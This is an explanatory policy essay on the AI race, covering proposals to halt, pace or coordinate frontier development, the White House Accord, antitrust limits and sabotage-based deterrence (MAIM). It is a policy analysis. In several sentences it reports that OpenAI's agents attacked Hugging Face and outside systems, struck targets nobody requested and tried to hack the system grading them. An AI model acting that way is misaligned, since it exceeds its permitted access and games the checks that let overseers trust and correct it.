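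Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, asks whether racing makes sense even if everyone else is doing it. She wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side can come out ahead in an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because another, Bob, might, and because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob. Whether sprinting is foolish depends on how much safer a slower pace is, how far one person's caution protects the others, and how bad it is to come second.

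Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, responds to the common objection that AI companies are obviously racing by arguing that what people do is poor evidence of what is good for them. In Grace's analogy, several cities might hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Another city would have no reason to join in just because it saw them doing this. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the existence of a race as proof that racing is beneficial, but it won't persuade people who have thought about what advanced AI will bring and expect it to be good.

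### Calls for a halt

Some people conclude that nobody should build superintelligence for now. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the statement's signatories. It also cites polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though that is easier to agree with than waiting while China goes ahead.

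Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the starkest case for refusing to race in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, racing is pointless whatever a rival does. But one country's refusal would not be enough to protect it, because a Chinese superintelligence would kill Americans just as surely as an American one. All states would therefore have to stop.

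Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI, describe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* what states would have to do to halt frontier AI development. States would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. This would include controlling specialized chips, monitoring large computing centers, protecting models and research secrets from theft, and planning for emergencies. Governments that aren't yet convinced of the danger could still build it, in case they changed their minds. The halt itself would come later, as a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last for decades. Barnett and Scher judge that this would carry a low risk of war and of losing control of AI, while an American national project would carry a high risk of both. They admit that a halt would be difficult to bring about, would delay AI's benefits, and is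 not a complete strategy.

A halt also needs a way to deal with a country that refuses to join. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, which Katzke and Futerman quote, Yudkowsky said that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Katzke and Futerman doubt that such enforcement would be necessary, since a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat, but Yudkowsky's proposal allows for a government that doesn't understand it.

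### If the other side carries on

The main objection to refusing to race is that a country that does so will lose to one that doesn't. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this argument against the October 2025 statement. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan to develop superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, and warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The blogger Scott Alexander has described a similar problem among companies, in which campaigners for caution mostly influence the developers who care about safety, so reckless developers may build advanced AI first.

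One argument for refusing to race is that a rival's speed depends partly on its competitor's. A country that sees its competitor slow down has less reason to hurry and fewer advances to copy. If the rival keeps racing, the country that held back can still respond, for example by offering an agreement with inspections, imposing sanctions or, more dangerously, threatening to sabotage the rival's projects.

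*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues against the idea that a valuable technology is bound to arrive as fast as possible. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. These cases show that restraint is less unusual than it sounds. But no government feared that a rival would use a vaccine to dominate the world. Nuclear weapons, which are also on Grace's list, are a closer comparison to AI. Restraint has been partial in that case, since most countries never built the weapons but nine have them now.

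The objection is strongest when the rival is reckless and can't be persuaded. Roussel and colleagues' game model includes this case, in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. Pausing is still the leader's best choice if it fears a catastrophe enough and is far enough ahead that it would probably win anyway. A lead of four to eight months may be too short for that.

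## The case for slowing down together

A developer that slows down alone risks falling behind, because its rivals may carry on. People who favor a joint slowdown, in which all developers slow at the same time, think most of those rivals would also like to go more slowly and keep up their speed mainly because they expect others to. Most supporters want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

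In an essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause for a time if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and it could verify that they had. A player in an assurance game would make the same offer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines this offer as a legal problem. Anthropic was unwilling to go first, because a pause by one company would change who was ahead without giving anyone else time to think.

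Appeals alone have achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that others would follow. Several older proposals try to give labs that confidence or reduce their need for it.

### Changing what the racers stand to gain

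OpenAI made one of the first promises of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise applies near the end of a race, when the leader could lose the most by being cautious. A leader whose nearest rival has promised to stop can spend a few extra months on testing without losing first place to that rival. The promise also makes second place more bearable for OpenAI, because it would have a part in the winning project.

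OpenAI left itself wide discretion over when to keep its promise to assist another AGI project. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) objects that the charter contains no measurable test of which projects are careful enough or how close to AGI they must be. The promise also works badly when the lead keeps changing hands. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level in late October 2026, and each could have argued that the other should assist. Because only OpenAI made the promise, a leader would still have to worry about its other rivals.

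In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked more generally when companies will cooperate on safety. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it would gain by not doing so. They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a part of the assurance game. With the invented payoffs given earlier, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. The table shows how each condition changes that threshold.

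| Condition | Change in the game | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Payoffs stay the same, but each side is surer of the other | 50% |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth 5 instead of 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone is worth 1.5 instead of 1 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3 | 33% |
| Shared downside | A race between both is worth 1.5 instead of 2 | 33% |

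Trust is therefore only one way to get cooperation, and in a prisoner's dilemma it doesn't help until someone makes joint restraint more valuable or racing alone less valuable. Askell and her colleagues recommended that companies correct mistaken beliefs about their rivals, work together on common problems, open themselves to outside oversight and reward high safety standards. Correcting mistaken beliefs raises trust, while rewarding high standards can change the payoffs.

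In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, which is meant to spread the gains from advanced AI. Companies would promise, before anyone knows who will win the race, to give away a share of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. One possible threshold is 1% of the world's annual economic output, or more than a trillion dollars today.

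How much the clause would weaken the incentive to race depends on who gets the money. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and racing raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The company will then race as long as the added chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing is below about 17%. If the winner keeps 60 and the loser gets 40, the company will race only if that chance is below 4%. But if the winner gives the 40 to people the loser doesn't care about, the limit returns to 17%, because losing is still worth nothing to the company, even though winning is worth less. O'Keefe and his colleagues wanted the money to benefit humanity as a whole. That might reassure employees who care about the world's share of the benefits, but it would do little to reassure a rival's investors. Companies would also still compete for next year's customers and for the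 power that comes with having the most capable AI.

A single joint international project would go further by eliminating rival projects. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only institution in the world that would be allowed to build the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other such work and share the benefits. Members would have nobody to overtake and less reason to fear being left behind. A looser design, often compared to the European physics laboratory CERN, would pool researchers and computing power for safety work while private projects continued. It would make safety research cheaper for everyone but leave most of the incentive to race in place. The exclusive version would require far more of governments, since they would have to agree on who controlled the project and find a way to stop outsiders from building their own advanced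 AI. It would also give a single institution whatever power superintelligence brings.

### The employees' statement

These proposals had little visible effect on the industry until the summer of 2026, when developers began to think that AI might soon automate AI research. In July, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents also alarmed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had long favored moving fast. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden." That same month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind roughly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release, and that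 some body should set standards and be able to limit access to dangerous systems.

Employees of the frontier companies then asked for a way to control the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. It had 1,134 signatories when it came out in July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later reached 1,386. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

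The signers asked only for the option of a slowdown and did not ask anyone to begin one. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that no developer was willing to stop on its own. But Zhao warned that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

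John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because he thought the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This bears directly on the assurance game, since people at each company would know that people at the others saw the need too. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. But a chief scientist's signature is limited evidence of what a company will do, because boards and investors also have a say in how fast it moves.

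A September 4 letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, which they would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The signers wanted the framework to accompany government action, and expected the technology to move too fast for anyone to wait.

### Amodei's three steps

Eight days later Amodei (2026) published the most detailed plan so far, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm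 with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act in the world well enough to be worth studying for those dangers. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that worry him, so researchers could put extra time to use. He thought a slowdown that gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

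The plan has three steps, which developers and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as the research group METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the way it trains them.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
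3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei puts embedded evaluators first, although they do not slow anyone down themselves, because no company will trust a rival's promise to go slowly unless somebody can see inside the rival's lab. Outsiders can learn little about a company's pace from its finished models, since it may keep its best systems for its own research. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. Of the five conditions, evaluators would raise trust. The limits in the second step would change the payoffs, but only if companies faced consequences for breaking them.

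For the third step, Amodei arranged possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, perhaps under a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argued that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is plausible if both sides slow by the same amount, but if only one does, a small difference in the speed of self-improvement could turn into a large lead. It is also unclear whether the United States and China could check each other's compliance.

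### The replies and the White House Accord

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, all responded publicly on the day the essay appeared. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes all three as agreeing with Amodei's proposals. Altman, who was the most specific, called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would have them too, and welcomed federal safety requirements. He also said the companies did not have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before starting work. Within a day, the heads of four competing companies had publicly favored going slower, but none had said how fast development should go.

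The Trump administration was less enthusiastic. The president suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy. On September 19 he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar," with few details. Ten days later he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

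1. They should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee the work and receive reports from the auditors and the teams involved.

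The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal requirements now but leaves open turning these measures into law later. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes the president calling the accord "morally binding."

The four commitments do not limit how fast a company may develop AI, and Gan's formal model implies that the accord would not slow the race. A company could have excellent controls, pass every audit and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allowed. The audits could make a later agreement easier, since companies would get used to letting outsiders in. But an auditor who visits to check a company's controls may learn much less about its pace than an evaluator based at the company.

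The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu reported that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### From promises to law

In November Amodei proposed a federal law based on at least five principles: risk assessments, tests and audits of models, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit that rules out full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. A government could use the first three to learn what companies were building and how dangerous it was, and the last two to restrain them.

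The main weakness of the September plan is that it is voluntary, so any company can leave when leaving becomes profitable. A law would fix this. If every American developer faced the same penalty for going too fast, careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage. A law could also bind a developer that never wanted to slow down. It would not bind Chinese developers, but Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

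He also tried to address the suspicion that companies want weak federal rules in order to avoid stronger ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, and obeying the new law would not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, agrees on both points and thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own.

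### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has kept the promise it could carry out alone. Embedded evaluators had begun work there by November, and Amodei listed further voluntary steps in line with his five principles. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions," while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Going public would have exposed the company to more pressure for quick returns, so the delay may help. But on the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products designed to make its AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Basu notes that during Altman's speech at the launch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

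Model releases have not noticeably slowed. Google began a run of four releases in seven weeks at about the time of the accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in the same period. Within ten weeks of their leaders' call for restraint, all three leading companies had released models stronger than their previous public best.

Release dates are an imperfect measure of pacing, which is mainly about how quickly capabilities grow, because a company may have trained a model months before selling it. The models released in October and November could result from decisions made before September, but an outsider would see the same releases if the companies had not slowed down at all. The public could tell these two explanations apart if the embedded evaluators published what they knew about the pace of work inside the labs.

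### What competitors may lawfully agree

Unlike most safety measures, a joint slowdown could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output usually belong to this group, and a promise among rivals to hold back new models looks very much like one.

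Safety is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by claiming that competition was unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of lawsuits and triple damages.

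The details of an agreement matter a good deal. Felstead's two articles suggest roughly the following division:

| What companies do | Legal position |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Companies test each other's models or share incidents and safety methods | Usually subject to the rule of reason, and often defensible |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain |
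| Companies promise each other to pause or limit their pace | May be illegal per se |
| Companies obey a law that makes all of them slow down | Lawful |

OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only ones that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain the limit. OpenAI's charter raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with another project, but it could hardly start assisting that project without the other side's consent, and their arrangement might then be an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

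Some of the most practical proposals fall in the uncertain row of the table. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Companies could do this voluntarily, through separate contracts with a common auditor, or under a formal agreement. The formal agreement would be the most reliable, but it would face what Felstead calls the "real quagmire," because the reporting duties and penalties that make it work would also give prosecutors the best evidence that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

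The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidance saying which kinds of safety cooperation they would judge by the rule of reason. They withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a joint inquiry into new ones. A company can also request a business review, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a particular plan. Congress has eased antitrust rules for joint research and for sharing information about cyber threats, and it could extend that protection to AI safety. But the joint research law excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to allow a pause.

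Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." That would allow companies to talk, but it would not give them permission to carry out a slowdown. Even if the FTC and the Justice Department promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies' public statements on the day of the essay amounted to an illegal pact that would give customers less for their money, and that the coordination began with the employees' statement in July. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.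 The plaintiffs will have to show that a handful of approving posts was an agreement, and the fast releases of the following weeks make it harder to argue that the companies were keeping one.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether competitors who slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance. One said industries had long used safety as a cover for standards that kept competitors out. Another thought even the rule of reason was a poor fit, because competition officials would have to weigh lost competition against safety, a judgment outside their expertise. A third wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not put safety first.

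### Who would set the pace

That last opinion points to a wider objection that a slowdown run by the leading companies would protect their position. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks the regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate, a view that *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports as his personal opinion. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion crosses party lines. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has ruled out an exemption for such powerful companies, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the liberal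 magazine *Washington Monthly*, calls the request "a ruse."

Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both agree to work at half speed. The follower now needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level, so the agreement has doubled the lead, measured in time. A leading company can therefore sincerely support an equal slowdown and still benefit from it, while a company that is behind has reason to refuse or ask for better terms. A fairer agreement might cap all companies at the same level of capability so that followers could catch up while the leader waited, though the leader would like that much less.

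A law would not have to keep out newcomers, though. Legislators could apply speed limits only to the few developers with the most capable models, leaving small companies unrestricted until they approached the frontier. If legislators set the limits themselves, the companies would not need an exemption. Altman's statement that the companies did not need an exemption to begin safety work also weakens the charge that an exemption was the only aim, at least in OpenAI's case.

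Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that Amodei's plan would ever hurt Anthropic much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, has argued that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm, and Karpf prefers this approach to rules the industry helps write.

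A proposal that suits its author can still be right, though self-interest is a good reason to read the details closely. Limits on recursive self-improvement would also apply to Anthropic, even though such self-improvement may be its best chance of extending its lead. The November proposals partly answer Karpf's complaint because they would leave liability in place and let states pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz doubts that bringing every other company up to Anthropic's standards would make the race safe, because he thinks those standards are still far too low for superintelligence.

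Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by a company have neither advantage. Evaluators on ordinary salaries would also be tempted to apply for jobs at the company they were checking, since Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the company or its investors paid them enough to remove that temptation, they would hardly be independent. He expects the result to resemble the relationship between Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

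If the evaluators were compulsory, as Amodei now proposes, a company could not send them away when their findings became inconvenient, but the question of who pays them would remain. The federal agency that supervises America's national banks employs its own examiners and covers the cost with fees from the banks. A similar agency for AI could choose the evaluators, set their salaries and bar them for some years from taking jobs with companies they had inspected.

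## The case for deterring rivals by threat of sabotage

An American limit on the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese developers, and no court could enforce an agreement between the two countries. Supporters of deterrence think the two can still restrain each other, because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. This argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

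*The Manhattan Trap* lists an attack on the leader's project as one of the dangers of racing. Under MAIM, the same danger acts as a restraint, because a government has less reason to start a project that it expects its rivals to disable.

### Why a state that is behind would turn to sabotage

A country that is losing the AI race and can't catch up must either trust the leader not to use superintelligence against it or stop the leader from getting it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no great power would choose trust. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. Other governments may also fear that the leader will lose control of its AI, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies.

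Sabotage also looks feasible today. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most labs have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

If the American government expects China to disable an American bid for superintelligence, it should hold back or negotiate. China should do the same if it expects American sabotage. As long as both governments believe these threats, neither has to carry them out.

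Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe this as the position states are in by default, and they do not recommend that anyone attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes the prediction that MAIM will happen from the view that it should, and notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* defends both. Hendrycks and his coauthors want to make the standoff more stable, partly by having states develop effective means of sabotage. A government that took this advice would help create the situation they describe.

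### From spying to missiles

MAIM relies on an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. A state would begin with espionage, which it needs anyway to learn what its rival is building. It could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. With each step, the state shows more determination and gives the rival another chance to back down.

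The threat can keep the peace only under certain conditions:

- Each state can see roughly how far its rival has got.
- Both recognize a line that no project may cross.
- Each state can carry out its threat, and its rival believes that it would.
- The response stays limited, so that stopping a project doesn't start a general war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections, talks about what AI activity would provoke sabotage, and building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Critics have doubted each of the conditions that deterrence depends on, and some doubt that the threat would work even if all of them were met.

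### Whether losing the project is punishment enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead with the project.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains the difficulty with a standard distinction. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its attempt will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens it with further losses. Sabotaging a project is denial, which has to be nearly certain to work when the prize is world dominance. Invented numbers show why. Let superintelligence be worth 100 to the state that builds it first, and holding back be worth nothing. The chance of being stopped that would deter the state then depends on what a failed attempt would cost it:

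| Cost of a failed attempt | Chance of failure needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 5 (the money spent) | 95% |
| 50 (plus damage to other industries) | 67% |
| 200 (plus a ruinous war) | 33% |

MIRI doubts that sabotage alone could come close to 95%. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run is sabotaged can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In two tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. MIRI admits that this evidence is thin. If MIRI is right, states would have to threaten punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

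Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops nobody. If states threaten to sabotage only the riskiest methods, a determined racer has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also divert money and time from research to protection, and if it ignores every warning, it reveals its intentions to its rivals. These effects might slow a race, but they fall well short of the assured malfunction in the theory's name.

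A short delay could also tempt the country that is behind to sabotage its rival. Sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would roughly erase their lead of four to eight months, and China might use the time to win. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI.

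### Progress that spies can't count

Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model from January 2025, which cost much less to build than American frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may steal its methods too. And a state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes it look less advanced.

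Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states can't see each other's progress well, but they say this makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but to get them it must threaten to respond to a violation it can't yet detect. It could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

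*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two competing firms, and one of its results supports the critics. In the model, the longer a firm can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the two to sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

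### A line that states approach by degrees

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at research done entirely by AI, rather than today's AI-assisted research. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, because a state could go from acceptable automation to a decisive weapon before its rivals could respond. A state could also reach the line by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none seems worth a fight. It might even reach the line unintentionally, since a model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. AI systems already help to build their successors, so some developers may be well on the way to the line, with no obvious point at which a rival should object.

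Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals would have time to act, because most forecasts put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also say that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. If talks fail to make a line clear, a state can use early sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far.

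The comparison with a cyberattack is imperfect because an attacker knows when it has shut down another country's power grid, while a developer that raises the automated share of its research from 60% to 70% may not realize that it has provoked anyone. A foreign government would also struggle to tell whether the share was 60% or 70%.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or at the large data centers that frontier AI requires. States could see those more easily and would have more time to act, but the earlier line would also delay some of AI's benefits. States would then be using MAIM to enforce something close to the halt that MIRI wants.

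### Projects that only missiles can reach

A state that expects sabotage can tighten its security, move data centers underground, or spread training over many sites. Spies and hackers might then achieve little, and a rival would have to choose between missile strikes and doing nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja think such protection would take so much time and effort that it would slow the state's AI development. They want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation.

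Delaney argues that, by this reasoning, people who want MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of security at AI labs, so that rivals can see inside and stop a project by cyberattack. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want strong security to protect the American lead. Poor security would also help terrorists get dangerous AI, which *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to prevent.

In a later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reject vulnerability as a basis for stability. They want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress. A country that can absorb an attack has less reason to panic, and its rival has less to gain from attacking. But this resilience would also protect a reckless project, so although it reduces the danger of war, it does little to prevent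 a loss of control over AI.

### False alarms

Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is close to superintelligence, and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. If they made the opposite mistake and missed a real project, their country could lose its independence. A frightened government may therefore prefer to act on weak evidence, and if its rival expects this, each has a reason to strike first.

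Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose a government makes 1,000 assessments of its rivals, and in 50 of them the rival does have a dangerous project. If its analysts recognize 90% of the real cases and wrongly raise the alarm in 10% of the others, they will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three alarms will be false.

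The ladder offers some protection, because a state that starts with minor sabotage can discover its mistake before it has done much harm. But starting small takes time, and a government that thinks its rival is weeks from superintelligence may skip the early steps. Slowing AI down may not help either. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes mostly from the long period before AGI, when nobody can be sure what a rival has. If she is right, MAIM could prolong the period when states are most likely to misjudge each other.

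### How far the nuclear comparison goes

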